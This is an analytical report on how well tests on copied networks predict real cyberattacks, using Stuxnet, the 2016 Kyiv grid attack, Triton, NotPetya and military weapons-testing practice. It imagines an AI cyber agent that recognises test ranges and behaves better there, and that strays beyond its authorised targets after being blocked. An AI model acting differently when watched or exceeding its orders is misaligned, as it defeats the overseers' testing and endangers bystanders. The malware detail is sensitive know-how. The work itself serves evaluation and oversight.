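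Suppose, as an invented example, that the depot agent recognises the range as a test in 80% of runs, and that it strays in 1% of those runs and 20% of the others. On the range, testers would see it stray in 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 4.8% of runs. At the depot, it would stray in 20% of runs if it always believed the target was real.

A range test could also overstate the harm an agent would do on a real network. An agent that treats the range as a game in which nobody can get hurt may attack the office computers there, but be more careful on a real network. Testers can't tell from the range score alone whether it overstates or understates the harm.

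Testers can make a range harder for an agent to recognise by adding the users, old files and untidy equipment that Zero Energy lacked. They can also rely less on the agent's restraint and more on a fixed guard. A test of the guard is informative even if the agent knows it is being tested, as long as it tries its hardest to get past the guard.

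## Past operations compared with their preparation

Only a real operation can show how well results on a copy predict what happens at the target. Outsiders can't make that comparison without knowing how the attackers prepared and what they achieved, and states rarely publish either. Some of the evidence comes from investigators who examined code, logs or inspection records, and some from unnamed officials and experts who talked to reporters. Analysts have filled many of the gaps with inference. The most detailed records concern Stuxnet and the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid.

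### How Stuxnet's makers prepared

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin gas at very high speed. The model it used, the IR-1, breaks easily. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions of Stuxnet that put stress on these machines, an early one by raising the gas pressure inside them and one from 2009 by changing their speed. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a study by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, found that the early version was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007.

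Public information about the Stuxnet tests comes from unnamed sources and inference. In January 2011, The New York Times reported that Israel had spent the previous two years testing the worm at its Dimona nuclear complex, on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. Globes' *NY Times: Stuxnet tested at Dimona* reproduces much of the report, and Reuters' *Israel tested worm linked to Iran atom woes* notes that it relied on unidentified intelligence and military experts. An American expert told the newspaper that the worm had been effective because the Israelis had tried it out. That may be right, but nobody can check it because there was no untested version of Stuxnet for comparison.

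If the newspaper's dates are right, the Dimona tests came too late for the early version, which was already in circulation by the end of 2007. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), citing intelligence sources, report in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* that the attackers carried out a sabotage test on centrifuges in 2006 and presented it to President George W. Bush, who authorised the operation once he had seen that it could succeed.

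Iran did not install the first centrifuges in the main halls at Natanz until February 2007, so the 2006 test could show that the method damaged a centrifuge but not that it would work with the control system Iran later used there. The attackers could update their copy, however. Zetter and Modderkolk report that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence got inside the plant before the summer of 2007 and that he supplied data for Stuxnet's development, help that the fuel depot's planners don't have.

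Analysts who studied Stuxnet's code also concluded that its makers needed a test site. In Symantec's main report, *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) thought the attackers would have had to copy the plant's control equipment, and guessed that the work took five to ten core developers six months. They called this scenario speculation. Langner went further and argued that the tests must have used a working cascade (a group of linked centrifuges) filled with real uranium gas, because an empty centrifuge reacts very differently to changes in pressure and speed. His argument is strong on what a useful test would have required but is weaker evidence of what the developers did, and he published it almost three years after the Dimona report.

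Symantec also found harder evidence about the last stage of preparation. Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, so Falliere and colleagues could compare when the developers built a version with its first known infection. The gap ranged from 12 hours to 28 days, with a median of 26 days. In the shortest case, the developers had at most half a day to test the finished program before it infected a computer. They may have spent months testing a nearly identical version, and a wrongly set clock could also distort these times. But if every modification required a new test, half a day would have been very little time to do it.

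### What happened at Natanz

The best public evidence of Stuxnet's effect comes from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who counted Iran's centrifuges every few months. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) analysed the inspectors' reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, after reaching a peak of 8,692. The clearest trouble was in module A26 of the Natanz plant, which had 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each.

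| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | At most 1 | 11 |

Even without sabotage, about 10% of IR-1 centrifuges usually fail each year, according to USIP's *Iran’s Nuclear Setbacks*. At that rate, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges would lose about 220 in three months, so a loss of 1,000 is more than four times the expected number.

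Faulty parts could also explain such a loss. Albright and colleagues thought this possible but odd, because the older module A24 had run fairly well and the machines in A26 had worked for months before they failed. Stuxnet's code also contains a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, the figure a government official had given the institute for the IR-1 in 2008. But the institute could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control units that Stuxnet targets, and the inspectors didn't know either. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. There is good reason to infer that Stuxnet led to the replacement of the machines, but only the replacement itself is well documented.

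The number of cascades enriching uranium in A26 fell by half between June and November 2009, before the mass disconnection. The later version of Stuxnet infected its first known computer on 23 June and may have needed months to reach Natanz, so something other than Stuxnet could have caused some of the early decline.

Analysts also disagreed about what the loss meant for Iran's nuclear programme. Output of enriched uranium rose during the three months in which the centrifuges broke, and Jones stressed in *What Cyber Attack?* (2011) that production had stayed steady. Albright and colleagues replied, in effect, that production had stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve. In February 2011 they called the attack's effect significant, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), although Iran had kept adding to its stockpile. Langner estimated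 that the attack had delayed the programme by two years.

Judging whether the tests predicted the result requires knowing what the attackers wanted. If they meant to destroy every centrifuge, they failed. Langner argued that they wanted to wear the machines out slowly and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. The early version fits this view, since it attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

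Even people who had analyzed the code found it hard to estimate the damage. At the end of 2010, The Langner Group expected that Stuxnet had damaged many more than the 984 centrifuges in six full cascades. Two months later, the institute still estimated the loss at about 1,000 centrifuges. Its analysts also could not tell from the code whether the changes in speed lasted long enough to break a rotor, or whether separate safety systems would intervene. Testers with a working cascade could have measured both, so a test like the one reported at Dimona could have provided good evidence that the tool ran and damaged centrifuges.

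Even an exact copy of the centrifuge hall would have provided less evidence about the effect on Iran's output, because it would not have included the storeroom. Langner estimates that in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. These spare machines were one reason production continued.

The copy would also have become outdated, because Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each cascade. Langner judged that these changes would have made the early version useless.

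### Why Stuxnet spread

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran, and roughly 40,000 were elsewhere. The count covered only computers that could contact the attackers' servers, and Iran had apparently blocked that traffic in August, so the true total was probably higher.

Langner rejected the popular explanation that a programming error let Stuxnet escape. In that account, an engineer at Natanz connected a laptop to an infected controller, the worm spread to the laptop, and it reached the internet when the engineer went online. Langner noted that the code on an infected controller had no component that could infect a computer. Stuxnet also never tried random internet addresses and moved only between computers that shared a network or exchanged files.

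Falliere and colleagues thought the spread was a side effect of the design. Engineers usually program industrial controllers from computers with no internet connection, so the attackers needed software that could copy itself across a local network and onto USB sticks. The early version had spread only through infected engineering files. Langner inferred that the attackers had since lost the person who could carry it to the right computer, or that they needed to reach equipment that other firms had installed. Contractors would then have taken the worm to their other clients, whose contractors would have spread it further.

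Symantec's data fit the design explanation better than the escape story. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The worm then spread to 1,800 computer domains, much as one would expect if it travelled through business connections.

The scale would have been hard to predict. In the same data, one starting point in March 2010 led to about 8,300 of the 12,000 infections (69%). The attackers' April version was almost identical, but its five starting points together led to at most 3,700. Falliere and colleagues had recovered only a small share of all copies, which could distort the comparison, but they suggest that the March infection may have begun in a department with looser security. A team that tested the worm on five ordinary office networks could easily have missed a network like that.

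#### Limits that worked and limits that didn't

Stuxnet's developers built in the kind of limits that Bellovin and colleagues later recommended. The version that changed centrifuge speeds did nothing unless it found enough motor-control units from two particular makers. The early version waited for a rare combination of conditions in the plant. Neither Langner nor Falliere and colleagues report wrecked machinery at any other site that Stuxnet reached. Such checks can also make a tool fail at its target. Albright and colleagues suggest that module A24 may have escaped visible damage because it used units from other suppliers.

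The limits on copying were much weaker. Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB stick after infecting three computers, but each newly infected computer could put it on another stick. If every computer infected one stick and every stick infected three computers, the tenth round alone would add 3¹⁰, or 59,049, infections. A tester who examined only one stick would see the limit work but would not see this growth.

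The attackers also could not call the operation off. Falliere and colleagues list a removal routine for infected computers, but Langner found no remote command that could switch off the code on infected controllers. After Iran cut the connection to the attackers' servers in August 2010, Stuxnet continued on its own.

How well testing could have supported the claim that Stuxnet would stay in scope depends on why it spread. If a bug let it out, a larger range might have exposed the bug. If the developers designed it to spread, they already knew it would leave the organisations where they planted it, and a range with several connected companies would only have helped them estimate how far it would go. Langner thought they expected and accepted the spread, since Stuxnet reported the names and addresses of infected computers to its makers. A better copy of the centrifuges would not have helped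 predict the spread in either case.

Testing could have supported part of the claim about collateral effects. Developers could have run Stuxnet against controllers from other facilities, such as a cement works, and confirmed that it did not interfere with them, but thousands of bystanders still had to find it and remove it from their computers.

### Ukraine's power grid, 2016

On 17 December 2016, attackers cut off part of Kyiv's electricity through a substation belonging to Ukrenergo, the national grid operator. OT Security Notes (2026) puts the loss at about 200 megawatts for an hour, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption. The malware they used is known as both Industroyer and Crashoverride. *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), by the American industrial security company Dragos, links the attackers to Sandworm, which OT Security Notes identifies as a unit of Russian military intelligence.

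In *Anatomy of an attack*, Dragos researcher Joe Slowik (2018) used files and logs recovered after the attack and found that part of it had failed because of an elementary coding error. One of the tools was supposed to disable protective relays, devices that disconnect electrical equipment before a fault can damage it. Its messages had the right form, but the program reversed the order of the four numbers in each relay's network address, so a message for 192.1.2.3 would have gone to 3.2.1.192. The attackers could not correct this during the attack by supplying a different list, because the addresses were fixed inside the program, and Slowik judged the tool effectively useless.

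The code shows the error, but the tool's purpose is inferred. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes Slowik's later theory that the attackers expected Ukrenergo's staff to restore power quickly. With the relays disabled, a surge could then have destroyed equipment and extended the outage to months. Dragos calls this the most likely intention. Slowik also concluded that the attackers had meant to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer. The attack did less harm than one on Ukraine's grid a year earlier, when some outages lasted up to six hours.

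Nobody knows whether the relay attack would have caused damage without the error. SecurityWeek reports that other safeguards might have protected the equipment. *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* adds that Ukrenergo's operators may have restored the power before the relay attack was due to take effect.

#### Whether a test would have caught the error

Testers could have found this error with a single relay of the right model, without an accurate copy of Ukrenergo's network, if they had checked whether the relay stopped working. They would have missed it if they had recorded only whether the program started and sent its messages.

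Even so, the error doesn't prove that the developers tested nothing. They might have given their test relay an address such as 10.1.1.10, which is the same when its four numbers are reversed. Or they might have tested the messages first and written the code that handles addresses later.

Slowik noted that the fixed list made the finished tool useful only in the target's network. To try it elsewhere, testers would have needed a range with the same addresses as Ukrenergo's relays. If the range had used other addresses, they would have had to change the program before each test and then change it back, so they would never have tested the version they used in the attack.

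The attackers may also have had little time. According to Slowik's logs, they were in the control network from 1 December, tested access to more than 100 named machines on 12 December, and distributed the malware on about 16 December. If they learned the relays' addresses only after entering that network, they had about two weeks to finish the tool and test it. But they may have known the addresses much earlier, since their first intrusion into Ukrenergo's office network could date from January.

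In other respects the developers had prepared carefully. Before the first outage, they had already built another part of the malware and timed it for 20 December, so the second strike was planned in advance. Slowik suggests that it combined two methods to get past safety mechanisms that stop some switches from opening in the wrong order. The developers understood the grid well but still sent messages to the wrong addresses, so a tool's sophistication does not show that anyone tested every part of it.

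The outage shows that much of the malware ran and had its immediate effect. Outsiders cannot judge whether it stayed in scope, because they have not seen the attackers' orders. One component could work through a list of targets, but it could also search its local network and contact every device there. A test on a range that held only the intended targets could not have shown whether that search would stay in scope.

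### Triton and NotPetya

In 2017, intruders put malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation exposed the intrusion. Safety controllers are meant to stop a plant when something goes wrong, so a test of a tool like Triton has to examine how they respond to it. If the intruders didn't intend the shutdown, a bench test on the same model of controller with the plant's settings might have warned them.

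NotPetya, the best-known case of collateral effects, appeared in Ukraine in June 2017 and went on to destroy data at companies around the world. CCDCOE's *Industroyer* cites research from 2018 that found the first evidence linking NotPetya to the malware used in Kyiv. Little is public about how its makers tested it. They could have confirmed on a copy of a few Ukrainian offices' networks that it ran, destroyed data and copied itself. They would have seen none of the damage abroad unless the copy included the connections between those offices and their foreign parent companies. It is also unclear whether seeing that damage would have made them call off the attack, so the damage is poor evidence that they tested too little.

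### Operations missing from the public record

These cases are a poor sample of cyber operations because some results are much easier to discover than others. Stuxnet is the clearest example. Somebody submitted the early version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The later version spread aggressively and attracted attention in 2010. It still contained the old attack code, which its makers had switched off but not removed, and that code helped researchers recognise the early version. Langner thought they might never have found the early version without the later one.

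Publicly known cases could overstate how often cyber operations fail if failures are more likely than successes to become public. Suppose states carry out 100 operations, 20 of them fail, and half the failures but only 5% of the successes become public. Outsiders would then know of ten failures and four successes, and would conclude that about 71% of operations fail, when the true figure is 20%.

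Leaks can bias the record in the opposite direction, because officials who are proud of an operation have reason to describe its preparation as thorough. Langner remarked that David Sanger, a New York Times reporter, had apparently found five to ten senior officials eager to boast about Stuxnet. The Dimona report may be accurate, but a state whose careful tests failed to predict a result would have little reason to tell a reporter about them.

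Secrecy also tends to hide either the preparation or the operation. The leaked Expedition Cloud files describe rehearsals in some detail but don't show what happened in any later attack. Investigators of the Kyiv attack could reconstruct much of the final operation but had almost no evidence from the developers. Stuxnet is the only case with much evidence about both, and the account of its tests depends mostly on anonymous sources. With so few cases, nobody can estimate how much testing lowers the chance of failure.

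No armed force has publicly documented a cyberattack by a fully autonomous AI agent. Stuxnet and the Kyiv malware both had fixed logic. An agent might have done better in Kyiv. If it had checked the relays and found them still working, it could have looked for the mistake and corrected the addresses. It might also have given up on the relays and tried to damage something else.

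## How other weapons are tested

Too few cyber operations are on record for armed forces to learn from them how far to trust a test. They have much more experience with other weapons, whose testers also have to predict results they can't fully try out. Testers can't bomb every kind of building, for example, or try a missile defence against a real attack before one happens. How well they can predict the results depends largely on what stays the same between the test and real use.

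| Weapon | What testers sample | What stays the same in use | How they state the remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions | Explosions, fragments and impacts | The explosive, and how materials break | A probability of damage |
| Missile defence | A few intercepts | The physics of flight, but not the attacker's tactics | A record of hits, plus model results for untested cases |
| Nuclear weapons | Stored warheads, and experiments without a nuclear explosion | The physics and the design | The margin for error compared with the uncertainty |
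| Autonomous weapons | Missions in chosen conditions | The hardware and, until an update, the software | "Sufficient confidence", without a number |
| Cyber agents | Runs on copies of a network | The agent, if nobody updates it | No public standard |

### Munitions

In a live-fire test, testers fire a real munition at a real or realistic target and measure the damage. For fiscal 2020, the Department of Defense budgeted about $69 million for a programme that covers live-fire testing, aircraft survivability and the group that produces the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals.

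The manuals turn measurements into predictions by combining data on the damage a weapon produces, its reliability and its accuracy with data on how vulnerable the target is to that damage. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, which covers fiscal 2025, calls them the Pentagon's sole source of effectiveness data for non-nuclear weapons. The group dates from 1968, and its manuals have since become software with more than 18,000 user accounts.

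Suppose the commander decides to bomb the depot's fuel pump instead of stopping it with software. Half of all bombs of this type land within 10 metres of the aiming point, a distance called the circular error probable (CEP). A bomb wrecks the pump if it lands within 15 metres, the lethal radius *R*. If the misses follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the chance that one bomb lands close enough is

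*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²) = 1 − 0.5^2.25, or about 79%.

If 5% of the bombs fail to explode, the chance of wrecking the pump falls to 75%. Two bombs have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.25²) of wrecking it, if one bomb's miss doesn't make the other's more likely. These figures are invented. In more realistic models, the damage tapers off with distance instead of stopping at 15 metres.

The calculation also assumes that the pump is where the planners think it is. If they have its position wrong by 40 metres, both bombs will almost certainly miss, and so will ten more aimed at the same point. This is why the group's software also includes a tool for measuring a target's coordinates.

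The physics behind these estimates doesn't change between the test and the strike. A charge that breaks a concrete wall in Maryland will break the same kind of wall anywhere else. The owner of a building can thicken the walls or move equipment underground, but this takes time and may show up in satellite images.

Analysts can also compare predictions with real strikes. Three recent US operations, including the attack on Iran in June 2025, used about 3,600 weapons. The group collects videos and reports of strikes, partly to check its software, and DOT&E counted more than 90,000 of these "strike products" in fiscal 2023. Cyber planners have nothing similar, because they may use a tool only once or twice before the adversary fixes the flaw it depends on.

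#### Estimating collateral damage

Before a strike, planners use the software to estimate how far away blast and fragments could harm people, and compare that distance with what they know about the surroundings. The group keeps testing less familiar cases. In fiscal 2025, it detonated munitions in the ground and beneath a two-storey building to measure the debris, craters and shock.

These estimates can also miss something important, such as a family sheltering in a basement that the planners think is empty, just as the depot's planners don't know about the sprinkler pump. But because blast weakens with distance, the bomb's planners only have to search within some radius.

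A network has no such radius. The sprinkler pump shares a controller with the fuel pumps, and NotPetya damaged some companies on other continents. The depot's planners would need to know every connection, including those through a contractor's laptop or a shared password, and they can't tell whether they have found them all.

### A cyber version of the manuals

The Pentagon has worked on an equivalent for cyberattacks since at least 2009, when US Strategic Command had a working group on an effectiveness manual for information operations. The current version is a programme called Cyber Operations Lethality and Effectiveness (COLE), which the munitions group also develops. NIEM, a US government data-sharing programme, describes a standard format for COLE's data as the first for characterising the effectiveness of cyber weapons across the Department of Defense.

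The group deployed COLE 4.1 in fiscal 2025. Planners can use it to model a network, look for weaknesses that a cyber tool might affect, and compare courses of action, including some that the program generates. It can import a list of the components in a piece of software, and it uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale for the severity of security flaws.

These inputs suit a defender better than an attacker. In fiscal 2025, American analysts used COLE to complete two aircraft assessments. They can ask the maker of an American aircraft for a list of its software, but they can't ask the depot's owner for one. A severity score also doesn't measure the chance that an attack on a particular network will succeed.

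DOT&E describes COLE's predictions as quantitative and accredited. Accreditation means that an official has accepted a model for a stated use, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than a record of correct predictions. DOT&E's account doesn't compare COLE's predictions with the results of real operations. A secret comparison may exist, but outsiders can't judge how accurate the predictions are without seeing one.

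Planners could write a formula for the depot much like the one for the bomb. Suppose that a piece of fixed-logic malware works in 98% of runs if five settings at the depot are as expected, and that the planners are 90% sure of each setting, independently of the others. The chance of success is then

0.98 × 0.9⁵, or about 58%.

A second bomb raised the chance of wrecking the pump from 75% to 94%. A second run of the malware raises its chance only from 58% to 59%, because the malware fails again if one of the settings is wrong. An agent might gain more from a second attempt, since it can look for another route, but its orders may forbid that route.

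The 98% comes from tests, while the 90% is the planners' opinion of how reliable their intelligence is. A bombing estimate also includes opinions, such as what a building is made of. Once testers have measured how a type of wall breaks, though, planners can use the result for years and in many countries, but the depot's owner can make an entry in a cyber manual useless with one update.

### Missile defence

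Testers can explode many bombs, but each missile-defence test uses up an interceptor and a target missile, and needs sensors, crews and a cleared area of sea and airspace. Testers may run only a handful in several years. If an interceptor hits its target in eight of ten tests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%, and that range applies only to attacks like the ones in the tests.

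Testers therefore also rely on computer models of the interceptor, its sensors and the incoming missile. They use the models to simulate conditions they can't stage, such as a large attack with many decoys. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes live testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible", and calls for rigorous statistical comparisons between model predictions and physical tests.

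Even a planned test may not happen. In fiscal 2025, the Navy meant to test an electronic system that helps destroyers detect and defeat anti-ship missiles, but bad weather and technical problems aboard the ship prevented it. Several demanding threats the system might face were also unavailable for testing.

Testers of the Navy's LRASM, an anti-ship missile, divide the work between flights and models. In July 2024, the Navy tried to test a missile with a live warhead but failed to collect the data it needed. In March 2025, Navy jets fired seven of the missiles at a moving target at sea. All the flight tests so far had taken place in benign conditions, so the Navy needed a model for harsher ones. It was still validating that model in fiscal 2025.

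Engineers have more reason to trust a model when it correctly predicts the results of tests that its builders didn't use to make it. If it predicts the interceptor's path correctly at two speeds, they have good reason to trust it at speeds in between, because drag and heating usually change smoothly. They have much less reason to trust its predictions about the enemy's decoys, because those are based on intelligence. This reliance on intelligence makes missile defence more like a cyberattack than bombing is.

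DOT&E's reports also show how to report missing evidence. The office wrote that it had "insufficient data" to judge the lethality of another anti-ship missile, although three live flights had shown promise. The Navy admitted that its damage model for a new class of supply ship couldn't give a representative prediction for underwater weapons. A report on the depot agent could similarly state that the testers have no evidence about what else is connected to the controller. Otherwise, a commander might assume that an empty column for collateral effects means there are none.

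Just as missile testers validate their models, cyber testers could validate their method of copying networks by trying it on a network their own side owns, such as one at an army fuel depot. One team could build a copy of the depot using only the kinds of information a foreign intelligence service could get, and predict how the agent would behave there. Another team could then run the agent at the real depot during planned maintenance, with the pumps already offline and staff ready to disconnect it.

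If testers did this at ten depots and the prediction was badly wrong at four, they would have a measured estimate of the transfer gap for their method. That estimate might still be too low for a foreign depot, whose owner may use unfamiliar equipment and hide more. But planners would have evidence from ten real networks instead of an assumption about how accurate their copies are.

### Nuclear weapons

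The United States carried out more than 1,000 explosive nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have had to judge, without exploding a warhead, whether ageing ones would work. Each year technicians take some warheads apart and look for corrosion, cracks and other changes. Scientists study the materials in experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and check their computer models against data from the old tests.

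The laboratories express their confidence as the ratio of a margin to its uncertainty. Suppose one stage of a warhead must release at least 10 units of energy to set off the next, and scientists expect it to release 16, give or take 2. The margin is 6, which is three times the uncertainty. If an inspection then suggests that ageing has reduced the expected output to 15 and raised the uncertainty to 3, the margin falls to 5 and the ratio to about 1.7. The warhead would probably still work, but the scientists would know to investigate.

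The laboratories can assess warheads without exploding them because they own the warheads and have decades of results from the same designs. They can also use physical theory to relate tests of the parts to the full explosion, which they can't test. A cyber planner has no comparable theory of how an unfamiliar network will respond.

One reason is that software often fails abruptly rather than gradually. A warhead that is slightly out of specification usually performs slightly worse, so a margin gives some protection against small errors. In the malware from Kyiv, one tool was useless because four numbers in an address were in the wrong order, an error that a percentage margin can't account for.

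Another reason is that people make the rules a network follows and can change them, whereas plutonium behaves the same way in every country. How a pump controller responds to a stop command depends on decisions by its manufacturer and the engineer who installed it, and either may change the response next month.

Computer science has permanent theorems, but some of the most general ones prove that certain tasks are impossible. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, implies that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever send a forbidden command. People can still prove such things about a particular program if they have its code and an exact statement of what it should do. The attackers have neither the code nor such a statement for the depot's network.

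They do have both for the guard, the fixed code that checks each of the agent's actions. Its developers could prove that it never passes a command addressed to a machine that isn't on the permitted list. The proof would hold at the depot as well as on the range if the guard's hardware and operating system work as the proof assumes. It wouldn't cover what the plant-data server does after it receives a permitted command.

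### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

Of the four classes, autonomous weapons are closest to the depot agent because they also choose their own actions. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on them, requires realistic developmental and operational tests that provide "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. The weapon must function as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and its design must minimize the probability and consequences of failure.

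The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator before continuing.

This requirement would suit the depot agent well. If the plant-data server rejected its instruction, an agent that met the requirement would give up or ask for new orders instead of going through the engineer's computer. Instruction 3600.03, the rule that does cover cyber tools, lists no such test consideration by name.

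The directive doesn't give a number for "sufficient confidence". It requires the Pentagon's head of research and engineering to oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. DOT&E is responsible for standards for realistic testing and for data collection after a weapon enters service. Officials must also watch for changes to the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.

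#### Why cyber tools are exempt

The first version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) said that the new version didn't change this, and referred to other policies.

Separate rules for cyber tools are defensible, since testing malware requires different ranges and skills from testing a drone. But the requirement to stop or ask concerns what a commander authorised, which matters as much for malware as for a drone.

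Removing the exclusion might change less than the exclusion's critics hope. The directive exempts some weapons from special approval by senior officials, including those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment under the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons. An agent that stops pumps without damaging them could arguably qualify. It would still have to meet the testing requirements, because the exemption covers only the approval.

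#### The revision in 2026

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In July, before the 3 September deadline, Tan still described the update as pending. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, or whether a new version would keep the cyber exclusion.

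Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up the fielding of weapons, compressed their testing or reduced the scope for human judgement. Congress has also considered its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive, while the Senate committee's version is more specific. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would approve the new rules.

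CSIS wants the revised definition to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human action, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. Its paper is mainly about software that directs drones, but the proposed definition would include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. On a plain reading, that includes a cyber agent able to wreck a pump, even if its orders are only to stop the pump for six hours.

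### Guidance on testing AI

Some Pentagon guidance covers AI generally, so the cyber exclusion doesn't apply to it. The ethical principles that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020 require its AI capabilities to have explicit, well-defined uses, in effect an operating envelope, and to be tested within those uses throughout their lives. The principles also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. That would be very hard for agents like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, which may have to work where no operator can reach them.

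The directive also makes the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for guidance on testing AI in autonomous weapons, and for developing common test tools with DOT&E and the head of research. Because the directive excludes cyber tools, it is unclear how much of this guidance testers of a cyber agent would have to follow.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), by a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that test methods for AI need to mature with the technology. It also noted that people learn a great deal about a system after its formal tests end, and recommended continuous testing with a smoother path from tests into training and operations.

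This advice fits an agent whose supplier updates it every few weeks. An exercise with the depot agent could provide evidence as well as practice if the staff record which version they used and log everything it did. Without the version number, a year of exercises might mix results from ten different models.

The existence of guidance is weak evidence that anyone followed it. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's October report on Pentagon weapons and projects that use AI. Officials said these don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

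### Widening the envelope in stages

Flight testers approach a new aircraft's unknown limits in steps. On its first flights, the aircraft flies at moderate speeds and makes gentle turns. Engineers predict how its wings will vibrate at the next higher speed, the pilot flies at that speed, and the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction. If the vibrations die away more slowly than expected, the aircraft doesn't go faster until the engineers know why. This precaution guards against flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing within seconds.

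Testers could treat the depot agent similarly, adding one difficulty at a time.

| Stage | What the testers add | What they need to see before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A copy on which the permitted route works | All actions stay on the two permitted machines |
| 2 | A server that rejects the agent's instruction | The agent stops or asks for orders |
| 3 | Active staff and defenders | The agent still stops when it should |
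| 4 | A real depot that the army owns | Results match the prediction from a copy |

If the agent goes through the engineer's computer at stage 2, the testers have found a fault before it could hurt anyone. They can then correct it and repeat the earlier stages.

The method works for aircraft partly because flutter often gives a warning, with vibrations taking longer to fade as the aircraft approaches the dangerous speed. An agent may stay in scope a thousand times and then leave it without any gradual change. The best substitute for this warning may be the number of forbidden actions the guard blocks. If this rises from one per hundred runs at stage 1 to thirty per hundred at stage 2, the guard is having to stop the agent far more often, even though nothing has got past it. A low count gives only limited reassurance, because the agent may not have met a situation in which it would try a forbidden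 action.

Pilots also have instruments that show when they are near a limit. Some of the depot agent's limits are just as easy to check, such as the controller's software version, but no screen shows whether the controller runs an undocumented sprinkler pump.

The step from the army's own depot to a foreign one is much larger than the others. The attackers can't divide it into smaller steps without entering the target and risking detection, whereas a pilot who sees something strange can slow down and land.

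### What software testers can do that missile testers can't

Cyber testers have an advantage over testers of many other weapons because they can run a tool thousands of times for little money. In fiscal 2025, the Navy tried to complete four warhead tests of one anti-ship missile, but DOT&E reports that a problem not yet explained left the fourth unfinished. Six more tests on rocket sleds would show whether the warhead survives impact and explodes inside the target, but the Navy planned only one for the next year and was still seeking resources for the other five.

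Unlike missile testers, who cannot return to the last second before an intercept, cyber testers can also restart a test partway through. For example, they can save the state of every machine at the moment the plant-data server rejects the agent's instruction, then restart the agent from that moment 1,000 times. If it heads for the office in 12 of those runs, they can examine all 12 and change one detail at a time to find the cause.

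Cyber ranges also allow better logging than physical weapons tests. They can record every message between machines, whereas a camera may miss the fragment that cut a cable. Testers can destroy a virtual controller as often as they like, so they don't have to save the most damaging tests for the end of the programme.

An exact reset also has to cover the language model. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may change it between runs, so testers need a fixed copy on their own machines. They also need logs that the agent can't alter.

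Testers who do this can learn more about how an agent responds to a rejected instruction than missile testers will ever learn about how an interceptor responds to a new decoy. They don't have this advantage with the depot itself, which they can't reset or fully record.

### Which practices carry over

The munitions manuals keep data about the weapon separate from data about the target, and cyber testers can do the same. They could report that the depot agent stops the pumps in 98% of runs under listed conditions, and leave the planners to judge how likely those conditions are at the depot. When new intelligence arrives, the planners can revise their estimate, and the tests don't have to be repeated. If the report gives only a combined figure of 58%, nobody can tell whether to improve the agent or the intelligence about the depot.

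Writing down predictions before a test also carries over to cyber tools, as does reporting "insufficient data" as a result. Both practices work for any system, however quickly the target changes. The directive's requirement to stop or ask doesn't depend on the target either, because it concerns what the agent does when conditions aren't as expected. Testers can also widen the envelope in stages, but only as far as the army's own depots.

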